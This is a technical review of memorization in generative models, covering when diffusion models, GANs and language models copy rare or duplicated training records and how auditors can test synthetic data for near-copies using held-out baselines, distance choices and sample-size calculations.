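When a record first appears in a model's outputs depends on both when the model stores it and how often the model outputs it. Suppose that 10% of the outputs are copies at some stage, spread evenly over the 20,000 strings. In 100,000 draws, each string appears 0.5 times on average and has a 39% chance of appearing at least once. A string that the model has stored equally well but outputs a fifth as often has only a 10% chance. It would probably first appear at a later stage, as if the model had memorized it later.

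### Records that a model stores but rarely generates

*From Modes to Memories* introduces a measurement for diffusion models, the critical scale, that can detect a stored record without waiting for it to appear in the model's output. The researchers give the denoiser, the network that estimates the clean record, a training record with no noise added. They then feed each output back in as the next input, keeping the noise level σ fixed. If the model has stored the record, the outputs stay close to it. Otherwise they drift towards a blend of other records. The critical scale is the largest σ at which the outputs stay within a set distance of the record for a set number of repetitions.

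For an ideal denoiser, which returns a weighted average of the training records, it is possible to estimate the critical scale by hand. Suppose a record is one of 10,000, and the other 9,999 all lie at the same distance d from it. At the record itself, its own weight is 1 and the combined weight of the others is 9,999·exp(−d²/2σ²). If σ is 0.2d, the others weigh 0.04 together, and the output stays near the record. If σ is 0.3d, they weigh 39, and the output moves away. The switch happens where the two sides roughly balance:

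σ_c ≈ d / √(2 log(1/θ))

Here θ is the record's share of the training data and log is the natural logarithm. The critical scale is 0.233d for one copy in 10,000 and 0.242d for two copies in 10,000. Doubling the number of copies therefore raises the critical scale by only 4%, while doubling d, the record's distance from the others, doubles it. The formula is better for such comparisons than for exact values, because solving the ideal case precisely at θ = 1/10,000 gives about 0.19d, or 0.83 of the formula's result.

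The paper first tests the critical scale on duplicated images by repeating 64 CIFAR-10 images between 2 and 800 times and training a model on them with the rest of the dataset. Images that appeared once had a median critical scale of 0.142, almost the same as held-out images at 0.137. For images with eight or more copies, the medians ranged from 1.04 to 1.43. Increasing the copies from 8 to 800 raised the median by a factor of only 1.38. A model trained without the duplicates gave the same 64 images values between 0.12 and 0.27, so the images were not unusual in themselves.

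Duplication had a much larger effect on what the model generated. The 64 images made up about 20% of the training rows, but 33% of the outputs were copies of them. An ideal denoiser generates each record in proportion to its number of copies, so about 20% of its outputs would have been copies of these images.

To study rarity, the researchers planted images from four increasingly strange sources among 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs: other CIFAR-10 photographs, photographs of objects that CIFAR-10 does not include, house numbers, and coloured handwritten digits. Each planted image appeared between 1 and 32 times. The researchers then drew 100,000 images from each trained model and searched them for copies. Separately, they flagged a planted image if its critical scale was higher than that of 95% of images from the same source that were left out of training. By design, this rule wrongly flags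 about 5% of images left out of training.

| Source of planted images | Copies needed to appear in samples | Copies needed for critical scale to flag them | Flagged among those that never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 8 | 8 | 25.6% |
| Photographs of other objects | about 8 | 8 | 22.0% |
| House numbers | about 8 | 4 | 48.6% |
| Coloured digits | about 8 | 1 | 88.2% |

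Images from every source needed the same number of copies to appear in the samples, however unusual they were. But unusual images needed fewer copies to leave a detectable trace. The critical scale flagged 8 of the 12 coloured digits that the researchers planted once.

None of the single-copy images appeared in the trained models' samples. A full memorizer, a model that only reproduces its training records, would output each of them about 9 times in 100,000 draws from the 11,512 training rows (10,000 images plus the planted copies). The chance that it would never output a given single-copy image is about 1 in 6,000. It would output each image with eight copies about 70 times, but the trained models output these images between 1.3 and 13.6 times on average, depending on the source.

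The researchers could not fully match the overall size of the digits' pixel values to that of the photographs, which could have raised the digits' critical scale regardless of rarity. To control for this, they planted each image in only one of two models. Single-copy digits had a critical scale about three times higher in the model trained on them than in the other. For single-copy CIFAR-10 photographs, the ratio was only 1.02. In the trained models, doubling an image's distance from the rest of the data raised the critical scale about fourfold, while doubling its copies raised it by about half. Both effects are stronger than in the ideal model. The distance figure is less certain, because the planted images covered less than one doubling of distance.

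Flagging a digit does not show that someone without the record could recover it. Computing the critical scale requires the record itself, so a flag shows only that the model treats the record differently because it trained on it.

Other measurements also show that models can store records that they rarely generate. A model trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images produced only 4 copies in 50,000 outputs, yet the critical scale distinguished its training images from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.897. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that diffusion models reconstruct noisy training images better than noisy unseen images, and that the difference grows with training, whether or not a given output is a verbatim copy.

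### Rare texts in language models

Several studies have found that language models memorize rare texts disproportionately often. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) scores texts using the counterfactual definition. The highest-scoring texts were mostly unconventional, such as text in capital letters, tables, bullet lists and passages in several languages. But the texts that were hardest to predict had low scores because even the models trained on them could not learn them, so a text can be too unusual for a given model to memorize.

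*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures rarity with TF-IDF, a score that is high when a document contains many words that are uncommon in the rest of the dataset. Among documents that the model had memorized, higher scores were strongly correlated with more memorization. The document with the highest TF-IDF, a sequence of Japanese words, was the third most memorized of 260,000 training samples, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token.

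Rare texts can be over-represented among memorized texts and still be a minority of them. For example, if 1% of all texts are rare but 5% of memorized texts are, rare texts are over-represented fivefold, yet 95% of memorized texts are common. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) reports that most of what the models memorized was highly duplicated text, whatever their size. It also shows that a common phrase can look rare because it is sometimes split into tokens in an unusual way. The resulting token sequence is rare, but the model is less likely to memorize it.

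*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that most sequences memorized by models of every size were either unconventional, such as code snippets, or highly duplicated, such as open-source licences. Some sequences memorized only by the largest model were rare in the training data, but these tended to be easy to complete.

Rare texts are easier to detect in language models because these models can usually be tested with a prompt. The single token that set off the Japanese sequence prompted the model to continue that part of its training data. Without the token, the model would have had to begin the sequence by chance. Many of these results therefore concern what a model has stored and provide little evidence about how often rare texts appear unprompted.

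### Whether the findings conflict

The researchers also meant different things by "rare":

| Study | What made a record rare | What the researchers measured | Result for rare records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues | An uncommon combination of features | When the record first appeared in samples | Later than common records |
| *From Modes to Memories* | Unlike the other training images | Appearances in 100,000 samples | Same number of copies needed as for common images |
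| *From Modes to Memories* | Unlike the other training images | Critical scale | Fewer copies needed |
| *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* | Visually unlike the rest of the dataset | Ease of identifying training images | Easiest to identify |
| *How much do language models memorize?* | Many uncommon words | How much the model had memorized | More than for common texts |

Neither experiment that counted generated samples found rare records appearing more often than common ones, but the experiments that looked for traces of records inside the model mostly found stronger traces of rare ones. These results are compatible because the chance of generating a record depends on more than whether the model has stored it. In the ideal denoiser, a stored record that is farther from the others stays stable at higher noise levels, but only extra copies make the model generate it more often.

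The results may still conflict on the order in which models store records. Those on strings and faces suggest that models learn common features before uncommon ones, and so would store rare records last. Those on planted images suggest that isolated records need fewer copies to be stored. But a string with a rare combination of rules still shares most of its parts with other strings, whereas a coloured digit has almost nothing in common with photographs of animals and vehicles. Training length also differed greatly, from about 170 passes through the data for the planted-image models to as many as 125,000 for the larger face model. Measuring the critical scale of every face at each stage of that longer training would show whether the model stored the rare faces late or only generated them late.

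Whether an output counts as a copy also depends on the record's surroundings. The expected number of recognizable copies of a record is the number of draws, times the chance that a draw lands near the record, times the chance that such a draw counts as a copy. In the kernel density estimate, 3,000 draws give 3 × 1 = 3 recognizable copies of the 100-year-old and 3 × 0 = 0 of a 40-year-old, even though the model draws from both curves equally often. If a neural network generated the 100-year-old a hundred times less often, the expected number would fall to 0.03, or about a 3% chance of one copy in 3,000 draws. The 100-year-old would still be more exposed than the 40-year-old, but a small sample would probably not show it.

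The sampling experiments on strings, faces and planted images used diffusion models, so the evidence for GANs is weaker. The discriminator's score guides only outputs that are already near a record, and few outputs are near an isolated record at the start of training. A GAN may therefore be more likely to leave out an isolated record than to copy it. This is an inference from how GANs learn, and confirming it would require an experiment with planted records.

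Models rarely generate rare records, but this protects those records only if the user cannot steer the model. In the kernel density estimate, a request for a patient aged over 90 would return a near-copy of the 100-year-old every time, because no other curve reaches that age. A caption or label can narrow the choice in a similar way, and the caption of a unique image may match almost nothing else in the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports recovering 3 of the 500 most atypical images in the training data of Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, but none of the 10,000 tried with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model.

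Developers can also raise the copying rate by repeating records from rare categories during training, which they often do so that the model learns those categories better. If the threshold of about eight copies from the planted images applied to their model, repeating a category ten times would be enough for a patient who appears once in the original table to start appearing in the synthetic one.

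## Setting up the test: held-out records, duplicates and the number of samples

The usual check for near-copies measures the distance from each generated record to its closest training record, called the distance to closest record (DCR). The DCR is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the units of the variables, the number of variables and the density of the data. The tester therefore needs a baseline of real records held out before training starts.

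### Why a distance needs a baseline

In *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025) describe CA-GAN, a GAN that generates intensive-care records for under-represented groups such as Black patients. To check whether it had copied real patients, they measured the Euclidean distance between synthetic and real records. The smallest distance was 52.6 for patients with acute hypotension (very low blood pressure) and 44.2 for patients with sepsis. They concluded that the synthetic data were not a mere copy.

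A hypotension record has 20 variables at 48 hourly points, or 960 values. If the distance of 52.6 covers all of them, it corresponds to a typical difference of about 1.7 per value. For blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, that would be a nearly perfect match. But if every variable had been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 1.7 would be larger than the typical difference between two unrelated patients, about 1.4.

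The study compares these distances only with those of two other generators. SMOTE, an older technique that creates records by interpolating between a real record and one of its neighbours, came within 0.0023 of a real hypotension patient. An earlier GAN came no closer than 65.95. This is farther than CA-GAN, but it probably reflects poor imitation rather than greater safety, because the earlier GAN's hypotension records hardly overlapped with the real ones in a two-dimensional plot.

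Marchesi and colleagues set some real patients aside but used them only to test prediction models, without measuring how close those patients came to the training patients. A synthetic patient at a distance of 52.6 from a training patient would be suspicious if no held-out patient came within 100 of a training patient, but unremarkable if several came within 40.

*Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) makes a similar argument for a generator trained on as few as 30 table rows. None of the distances to the training rows were near zero, which rules out exact copies in the tables examined. But 30 rows usually lie far apart, so a generated row could be much closer to one of them than a new real row would be, even if the distance is well above zero.

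*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) does include a baseline. The method publishes noisy counts from a private table and generates synthetic rows from those counts. Nnona compared it with other generators on Adult, a public table of 32,561 people and their incomes, using 26,048 rows for training and 6,513 for testing. The distance between two rows was the sum of their differences over 15 columns, with numerical columns scaled from 0 to 1 and each mismatched category counting as 1.

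The median distance from a test row to its closest training row was 0.145. Rows from most generators had a higher median distance, but the median was 0.105 for a language model that Nnona fine-tuned on the real rows. That model's rows were therefore closer to the training data than new real rows typically are.

That could mean copying, but it could also mean that the model mostly produces typical rows, which have close neighbours in any sample of real data. *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) notes that a record's distance depends on whether it is typical or an outlier. The solution is to measure each generated record's distance to both the training set and a held-out set. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes calculating the share of generated records that are closer to the training set than to the held-out set. If the two sets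 are the same size and the model hasn't copied, that share should be about 50%.

### Split by person, before training

The tester has to choose the held-out records before training starts. The developer must not use them to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, because those decisions would then favour models that happen to fit these records. A developer who stops training when the error on unseen records rises therefore needs separate records for this.

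The split should put all of a person's records on the same side, either training or held-out. Suppose a hospital stored the 3,343 hypotension patients as one row per hour, giving 160,464 rows. A random split of the rows would put some hours of almost every patient on both sides. If the model then produced a slightly altered version of a patient's ten o'clock row from the training set, the altered row might be just as close to the same patient's nine o'clock row in the held-out set, and the test would then count it as ordinary output. The same problem arises with several scans of one patient or several photographs of one face.

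CoRTeC uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one row can change a model's output. The limit is five times looser for a person who contributes five rows, so Nnona's software requires the user to declare the largest number of rows that any one person contributes.

*Diffusion-nested Auto-Regressive Synthesis of Heterogeneous Tabular Data* (2024) holds out half the data and generates a synthetic set of the same size as each half. This makes the comparison simple, but it halves the training set, and models trained on less data tend to copy more. The developer may want to retrain on all the records after the test, but that would leave no held-out records, and the test result would apply to the earlier model rather than the released one.

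### Count the duplicates

A model is more likely to copy a record that is repeated in the training set. In the image experiments, pictures began to appear in samples when the training set contained about eight copies of them. The tester should therefore note how often each record occurs, so that anyone who later finds a near-copy can tell whether repetition might explain it.

Records that appear in both the training and held-out sets can hide copying. Suppose one patient's record is in both sets, and 20 of 1,000 generated records are exact copies of it. Each copy is at distance zero from both sets. The usual rule divides ties equally, so ten copies count towards each set and the copying does not raise the share of generated records counted as closer to the training set. Keeping all of a person's records on the same side of the split prevents this.

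Real records sometimes match by chance, so deleting every match across the split would be a mistake. In Nnona's data, 0.11% of the test rows, about 7 of 6,513, exactly matched a training row. At that rate, 1,000 new real rows would contain about one match. If a tester removed such rows from the held-out set only, a generator that produced common rows at the right rate would look as if it had copied them. *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* recommends expecting about as much duplication in the synthetic data as in the original.

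Chance matches become much more frequent when a table has fewer identifying columns. The Adult dataset has one column of nearly unique values, and when Nnona ignored it, 10% to 16% of the rows in CoRTeC's 300-row tables matched a real row on all the other columns.

In image datasets, many repeats differ by a crop or a shift of a few pixels, so an exact search misses them. The tester can search for near-duplicates with a suitable distance measure and assign each group to one side of the split.

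### Match the sizes of the comparison sets

The more records a set contains, the closer its nearest record is likely to be to a generated sample. If records vary in d independent ways, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the size of the set. With d = 5 and nine times as many training records as held-out ones, the nearest held-out record is typically 9^(1/5) ≈ 1.55 times as far away as the nearest training record, even if the model has copied nothing.

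The share of generated records closer to the training set than to the test set also depends on the sizes of the two sets. Without copying, its expected value is the number of training records divided by the total number of training and test records (*Creation begins with understanding*, 2026). *TabKDE* (Alishahi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists splits inherited from earlier work, including one for a table called Default with 27,000 training rows and 3,000 test rows, which gives an expected share of 90%. In the paper's own comparison of generators, where the expected share was 50%, SMOTE scored about 91% on Default. A tester who ignored the 9-to-1 split could mistake a generator that doesn't copy for one that copies as much as SMOTE.

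To match the size of the 6,513-row test set, Nnona drew a random 6,513 of the 26,048 training rows. For every generator, between 47% and 54% of the synthetic rows were closer to this training subset than to the test set. Nnona concluded that the fine-tuned model's small distances reflected typical rows rather than copying.

The result of this test is easy to interpret, but the test is weak because the subset contains only a quarter of the training rows. A copy of any other training row is equally likely to be closer to either set. If a fraction c of the output consists of near-copies of random training rows, the expected share of rows closer to the subset is 0.5 + c/8. A model that only copied would score 62.5%, and one that copied nearly a third of its rows would score about 54%. Nnona also compared every synthetic row with all the training rows and found no exact copies. That result and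 the model's fine-tuning under differential privacy make wholesale copying unlikely, but the paired check adds little evidence about slightly altered copies.

The choice of design has a large effect on what a test can detect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated records are near-copies of random training records:

| Comparison | Expected share without copying | Expected share with 100 near-copies | Shift, in standard deviations |
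|---|---|---|---|
| Half the data for training, half held out | 50% | 55% | 3.2 |
| 80% for training, 20% held out, all training records used | 80% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 80% for training, 20% held out, equal-sized training subset | 50% | 51.25% | 0.8 |

The standard deviations are calculated as if the generated records were independent. When the held-out set is small, a test that uses all the training records and corrects the expected share is about twice as sensitive as Nnona's design.

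### Fix the decision rule in advance

A tester can choose among many distances, thresholds and random subsets. If each of 20 independent variations has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer who wants a clean result could also try variations until the model passes. The tester should therefore write down the distance, the number of samples and the threshold before looking at any results.

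For 1,000 generated records and an even split between training and held-out data, a reasonable rule would be to investigate if 527 or more are closer to the training set than to the held-out set, which happens by chance less than 5% of the time. For exact matches on a table like Adult, where about 1.1 are expected per 1,000 rows, four or more would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time.

*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses a different kind of rule. It measures the distances between two sets of real records, takes a low percentile of those distances as a cut-off, and counts the generated records that fall below it. The tester has to fix the percentile in advance. None of these rules would detect one copied patient among 1,000 ordinary records, so the plan should also include inspecting the closest pairs by hand.

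### Add a positive control

A test that finds no copies is informative only if it would have detected them in the output of a model that copies. To check this, the tester can run it on real training rows as if they were synthetic and see whether it detects them.

Nnona did this for four membership inference attacks on 3,000 training rows and 3,000 held-out rows. The control table contained 200 of those 3,000 training rows, plus 900 random rows from the full training set. About 104 of the random rows would also be among the 3,000, so roughly 300 of the 3,000 had an exact match in the control table. An attack that looks only for exact matches should have an AUC of about 0.55, because it identifies a tenth of the training rows and guesses on the rest. Nnona reports the advantage, defined as twice the distance of the AUC from 0.5, which should therefore be about 0.10. The measured value was 0.098.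 The other three attacks also detected the control. On the tables that CoRTeC generated from Adult, the strongest attack had an advantage of only 0.035.

A table made entirely of real rows is an easy case, however, and this control did not test the distance check. A more demanding control would replace a known share of the synthetic table with training rows, to show how much copying the test could miss. With 1,000 records, an even split and the threshold of 527, replacing 10% of the records would raise an alarm about 94% of the time, but replacing 1% would raise one only about 9% of the time.

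The control should also include altered copies, since a model rarely reproduces every value exactly. SMOTE is convenient for this because it needs no training and runs in seconds. On one of their datasets, Alishahi and colleagues found that all of SMOTE's synthetic rows were closer to the training set than to the held-out records.

### Search in both directions

A tester can measure the distance from each generated record to the closest training record to find how much of the output is copied. To find whose data the output exposes, the tester measures from each training record to the closest generated one. *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (2023) calls these synthetic-to-real and real-to-synthetic distances, respectively.

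The share of generated rows that are copies and the number of people whose records are copied can differ greatly for the same table. Nnona asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model from Google, to write rows for the Adult table from the column names alone. The model had memorized the opening rows of the public file, and 208 to 211 of every 300 rows it wrote were exact copies. These copies came from only 22 to 24 different rows, so about 70% of the output was copied but fewer than one in a thousand people in the file were exposed. By contrast, a table of 10,000 rows in which 1% were copies of different people's records would expose 100 people.

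Held-out records are not a reliable baseline if a language model may have seen the public dataset they come from during its original training. Of the 6,000 rows that the membership attacks tested, five matched Gemini's output, and two of those were held-out rows, because Gemini had learned the file before Nnona split it.

Searching from the training records also needs a baseline. For each training record, van den Burg and Williams divide the distance to the closest held-out record by the distance to the closest generated one. A ratio above 1 means the closest generated record is nearer to the training record than any held-out record is. In the table with one 100-year-old and no other patient over 60, if the closest held-out patient is 60 and the closest generated patient is 98, the ratio is 40/2 = 20.

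They warn that the ratio is very noisy for a single record, because it depends on which samples the tester draws. In a VAE trained on photographs of faces, it did not correlate strongly with their counterfactual memorization score. The search therefore identifies people exposed in a particular set of outputs, and can miss a record the model has memorized but not yet generated.

### How many samples to draw

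The 100-year-old had a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 draws, and the same calculation works for any record. If a record appears with probability p per draw, the chance that N draws all miss it is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so a tester needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of seeing the record. For a record that appears on average once in 10,000 draws, that is about 30,000 draws.

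The same calculation works in reverse. If N draws contain no near-copy of any record, the tester can be 95% confident that the overall rate of near-copies is below about 3/N:

| Draws without a near-copy | Upper limit on the copying rate | Near-copies in a further million draws at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

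The diffusion model that produced no copies in 10,000 samples after training on all of CIFAR-10 could therefore still copy up to about once in 3,300 samples. Van den Burg and Williams raise the same objection to papers that show a few samples beside their nearest training images. If none of 20 samples is a copy, the copying rate could still be as high as 14%.

Several things increase the number of draws needed. If the tester's distance measure catches only half of all near-copies, the tester needs 6/p draws. For a 95% chance of finding all 100 exposed records, each copied with probability p per draw, the tester needs about 7.6/p draws. If users can request particular labels or prompts, the tester has to sample each one separately, because a record that is rarely copied overall may be copied often under one of them. Detecting a copying rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of 200 labels would take 3,000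 draws per label, or 600,000 in total.

### One released table or an open model

If a hospital publishes a single synthetic table and keeps the model private, the tester can compare every published row with every training row and doesn't need to estimate a copying rate from samples. If this check finds no near-copies, the table contains none that the chosen distance can detect, whatever the model's copying rate.

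That result does not apply to a second table from the same model. Finding no near-copies in N rows only puts an upper limit of about 3/N on the copying rate. At that rate, another table of the same size would have a 95% chance of containing at least one near-copy, so the hospital has to check every new table.

Anyone who can query a released model can keep drawing samples, so the audit has to cover far more draws than the users will make. To be 95% confident that M draws have at most a 5% chance of producing a near-copy, the tester must show that the copying rate is below about 0.05/M, which takes roughly 58 × M draws without a near-copy. A service that capped its users at 10,000 records in total would need about 580,000 audit draws with no near-copies. If there is no cap, no amount of sampling is enough, and the developer needs a privacy limit that holds for any number of draws, such as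 the one provided by training with differential privacy.

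## Choosing a distance that recognises a copy

A tester who draws 30,000 samples still has to decide which are near-copies, and the result depends on how they measure distance. A poor measure can place a copied patient record far from the original, or two unrelated photographs close together.

### Putting ages, bills and diagnoses on one scale

Most table rows mix numbers with categories such as a diagnosis. A common distance, which Nnona used for the Adult table, adds up the numeric differences and counts each mismatched category as 1. *StructSynth* (2025) gives a similar formula. In the original units, the column with the largest numbers determines which record is nearest, because a difference of a thousand dollars outweighs any difference in age. Testers therefore rescale the numeric columns, as Nnona did. The Gower distance, which *CDMD* (2026) uses to check a diffusion model for tables,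 also divides each numeric difference by the column's range, then averages over all the columns.

The choice of scale can change which record is nearest. Suppose the ages in a hospital table run from 18 to 98. Half of the bills are below $20,000 and 98% are below $60,000, but one patient's bill came to $2 million. The model generates a 50-year-old with a bill of $20,000. Patient A in the training data is 50 and paid $60,000, and patient B is 58 and paid $21,000. Adding the differences in the two columns gives:

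| Scaling | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 1,008 | B |
| Age and bill divided by their ranges | 0.02 | 0.10 | A |
| Age divided by its range, bill as a percentile | 0.48 | 0.12 | B |

The generated patient looks like a near-copy of A under the second scaling and nothing like A under the third. This happens because the $2 million bill squeezes 98% of the other bills into 3% of the range. Percentiles avoid that problem but can make very different outliers look close. If the table has 1,000 patients and no other bill exceeds $500,000, a generated bill of $500,000 is only 0.001 away from the $2 million one. A tester who cares about outliers should use both scalings.

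A distance must also set how much a mismatch between categories counts. Many programs replace a category column with one column per category, with a 1 for the row's own category and 0 elsewhere. Two rows with different diagnoses then differ in two columns, so their Euclidean distance is √2, while the largest possible difference in a numeric column is 1. *XGenBoost* (2026) warns that this overweights the categories. It uses ½ in place of 1 and sums the absolute differences. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) keeps the Euclidean distance and divides the category columns by √2. Both methods make a mismatch count as 1.

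Both corrections make a mismatch count as 1, but they can still pick different nearest records. With absolute differences, a mismatch counts ten times as much as a numeric difference of 0.1. The Euclidean distance squares the differences, so the mismatch counts a hundred times as much. Dividing each category column by its standard deviation is worse for rare records. If one patient in 1,000 has a diagnosis, its column has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so getting it wrong adds about 32 to the distance. A row that copied everything about that patient except the diagnosis would look farther away than an unrelated record.

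The Gower distance also treats every mismatch between categories alike, so two kinds of heart disease are as far apart as heart disease and a broken leg. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) suggests arranging the categories in a tree and counting the steps between them, though this doesn't help with columns that have only two values. For free text, a tester can count character changes, as Ward and colleagues did for table rows, and divide by the length of the text. Changing one letter in a 200-character note then adds 0.005 to the distance rather than 1.

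Some tests leave out columns. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) compares rows only on numeric columns, each divided by its standard deviation, and counts a generated row as a near-duplicate if it lies within 0.01 of a real one. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, a copy with the age changed by one year lies 0.067 away and is not counted. The test also misses any row that repeats a real person's postcode, occupation and diagnosis with different numbers.

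### Many columns make strangers look equally far away

Each intensive-care record that CA-GAN generates has 960 values. If these values were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the squared difference between two unrelated patients would average 2 per value, so their distance would be about √(2 × 960) ≈ 44. Nearly all pairs would be within 2 or 3 of that distance, and the nearest of 3,343 patients would still be about 41 away. With only five values per record, the nearest patient would typically be at about a sixth of the average distance.

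An exact copy has a distance of zero, so it stands out however many columns there are, but a partial copy may not. A generated record that reproduced half of a patient's 960 values and drew the rest independently would lie about 31 from that patient, much closer than any unrelated patient. If it reproduced only a tenth of the values, the distance would be about 42, and an unrelated patient would probably be nearer. In real records, one hour's blood pressure resembles the next hour's, so 960 values behave like far fewer independent ones and the effect is milder.

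The tester can reduce the problem by repeating the search on small groups of columns. A useful group combines details that an outsider might already know, such as age and postcode, with the sensitive ones. The tester should fix the groups, like the decision rule, before seeing any results.

### Why pixel distance fails

The simplest distance between two images is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so does the distance.

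A small shift can make this measure miss a copy. Suppose a model reproduces an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each four pixels wide, but shifts it two pixels to the right. Half of the pixels switch between black and white, and the distance is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A blank grey image is 0.5 from the original, so it counts as a closer match than the copy.

Plain backgrounds cause the opposite error. Nasr and colleagues, in a study usually cited as Carlini et al., searched for copies among images generated by models trained on CIFAR-10. With a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. In larger images, they found that many outputs looked alike only because they shared a grey background. Suppose two photographs have the same background but different objects that fill a sixteenth of the frame, where the pixels differ by 0.4. The overall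 distance is √(0.4²/16) = 0.1, small enough to pass for a copy. Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles, which here is 0.4.

For CIFAR-10, they instead calibrated the distance to the neighbourhood. They divided the distance from a generated image x̂ to its nearest training image x by half the average distance from x̂ to its 50 nearest training images:

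ℓ(x̂, x) = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / (0.5 × average ℓ₂ from x̂ to its 50 nearest training images)

One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images of skies were about as close. If the 50 nearest were 0.07 away on average, the sky's calibrated distance would be 1.7. A copy was 0.07 from its original, slightly farther than the sky was from its nearest training image, but almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away. If its 50 nearest were 0.2 away on average, its calibrated distance would be 0.7.

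Calibration can miss copies of repeated images, which models copy most. If the training set holds 50 near-identical versions of a picture and the output is 0.03 from all of them, the calibrated distance is 2, so the copy looks less suspicious than the sky image. The tester has to remove duplicates from the comparison set before calibrating.

### The extraction experiments of 2023

In their extraction attacks on large image models, Nasr and colleagues counted an output as a near-copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image, or about 38 levels out of 255. This is close to the threshold Feng had used for GANs. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by only about 0.02. A stricter definition also limits how many training images may lie within the threshold, which distinguishes copies of rare images from copies of images that appear thousands of times.

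*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* mainly targeted Stable Diffusion, which had trained on 160 million images. It used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images to generate 500 pictures each, or 175 million in total. It predicted that the model had memorized an image if at least 10 of the 500 pictures for its caption were nearly identical to one another. This found 94 images within the distance threshold, and judging the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates by eye brought the total to 109. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although the search had deliberately started from duplicated images. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person.

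Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images tested. This was reported as a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the Imagen test used only the 1,000 most duplicated captions in its data, while the Stable Diffusion search went down to the 350,000th most duplicated.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" looked for the most atypical training images by ranking each image by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, measured with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It recovered 3 of these atypical images from Imagen, each of which appeared only once in the training data, and none from Stable Diffusion. The paper attributes the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. However, the method only detects an image that the model reproduces in at least 10 of 500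 attempts with the image's own caption, so it would probably have missed any images that Stable Diffusion could have reproduced in 1% of attempts.

For CIFAR-10, they searched about a million outputs from 16 diffusion models, again trained on random halves of the data, using the calibrated distance. They found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. They then drew a million images from each of seven existing models that other researchers had trained on all of CIFAR-10:

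| Model | Type | Training images copied | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

At the same FID, the diffusion model copied twice as many images as the best GAN. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that better models copy more, though this pattern is inconsistent among the GANs. If StyleGAN-ADA produced each of its 150 copies once, about one in 7,000 of its outputs was a copy, so a sample of 500 would very likely contain none.

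Different kinds of model also tended to copy the same images. A StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 copied 361 images, and 244 of these were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had copied, where about 10 would be expected by chance. This suggests that some images are easier to copy whatever the model. However, the same calibrated distance produced both lists, so any training images it tends to match wrongly would appear in both.

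Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images with far less computation than earlier work. The paper reports copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, some of which were trained on data with duplicates removed. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the CIFAR-10 search needed the training set and several models trained on different subsets. An outside attacker would rarely have these, but a developer checking its own model would have at least the training set.

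Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, gave Stable Diffusion 3 the 500 captions that researchers commonly use to make version 1.4 copy its training images, and saw little copying. They note that version 3 may have memorized images with different captions.

### Embeddings trained to recognize copies

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Similar images get similar lists, but what counts as similar depends on how the network was trained. CLIP embeddings mostly reflect the subject of a picture, so two unrelated beach photographs may have similar embeddings. Nasr and colleagues found that neither CLIP nor a standard measure of structural similarity could reliably identify copies on CIFAR-10.

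Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD) is a network trained to recognize altered copies. *MONET* (2026) used it to remove duplicates from an image dataset and reports that it catches mirror images, large crops, colour changes and added watermarks. SSCD also gave a similarity of 0.91 to two pictures showing the same portrait beside different quotations.

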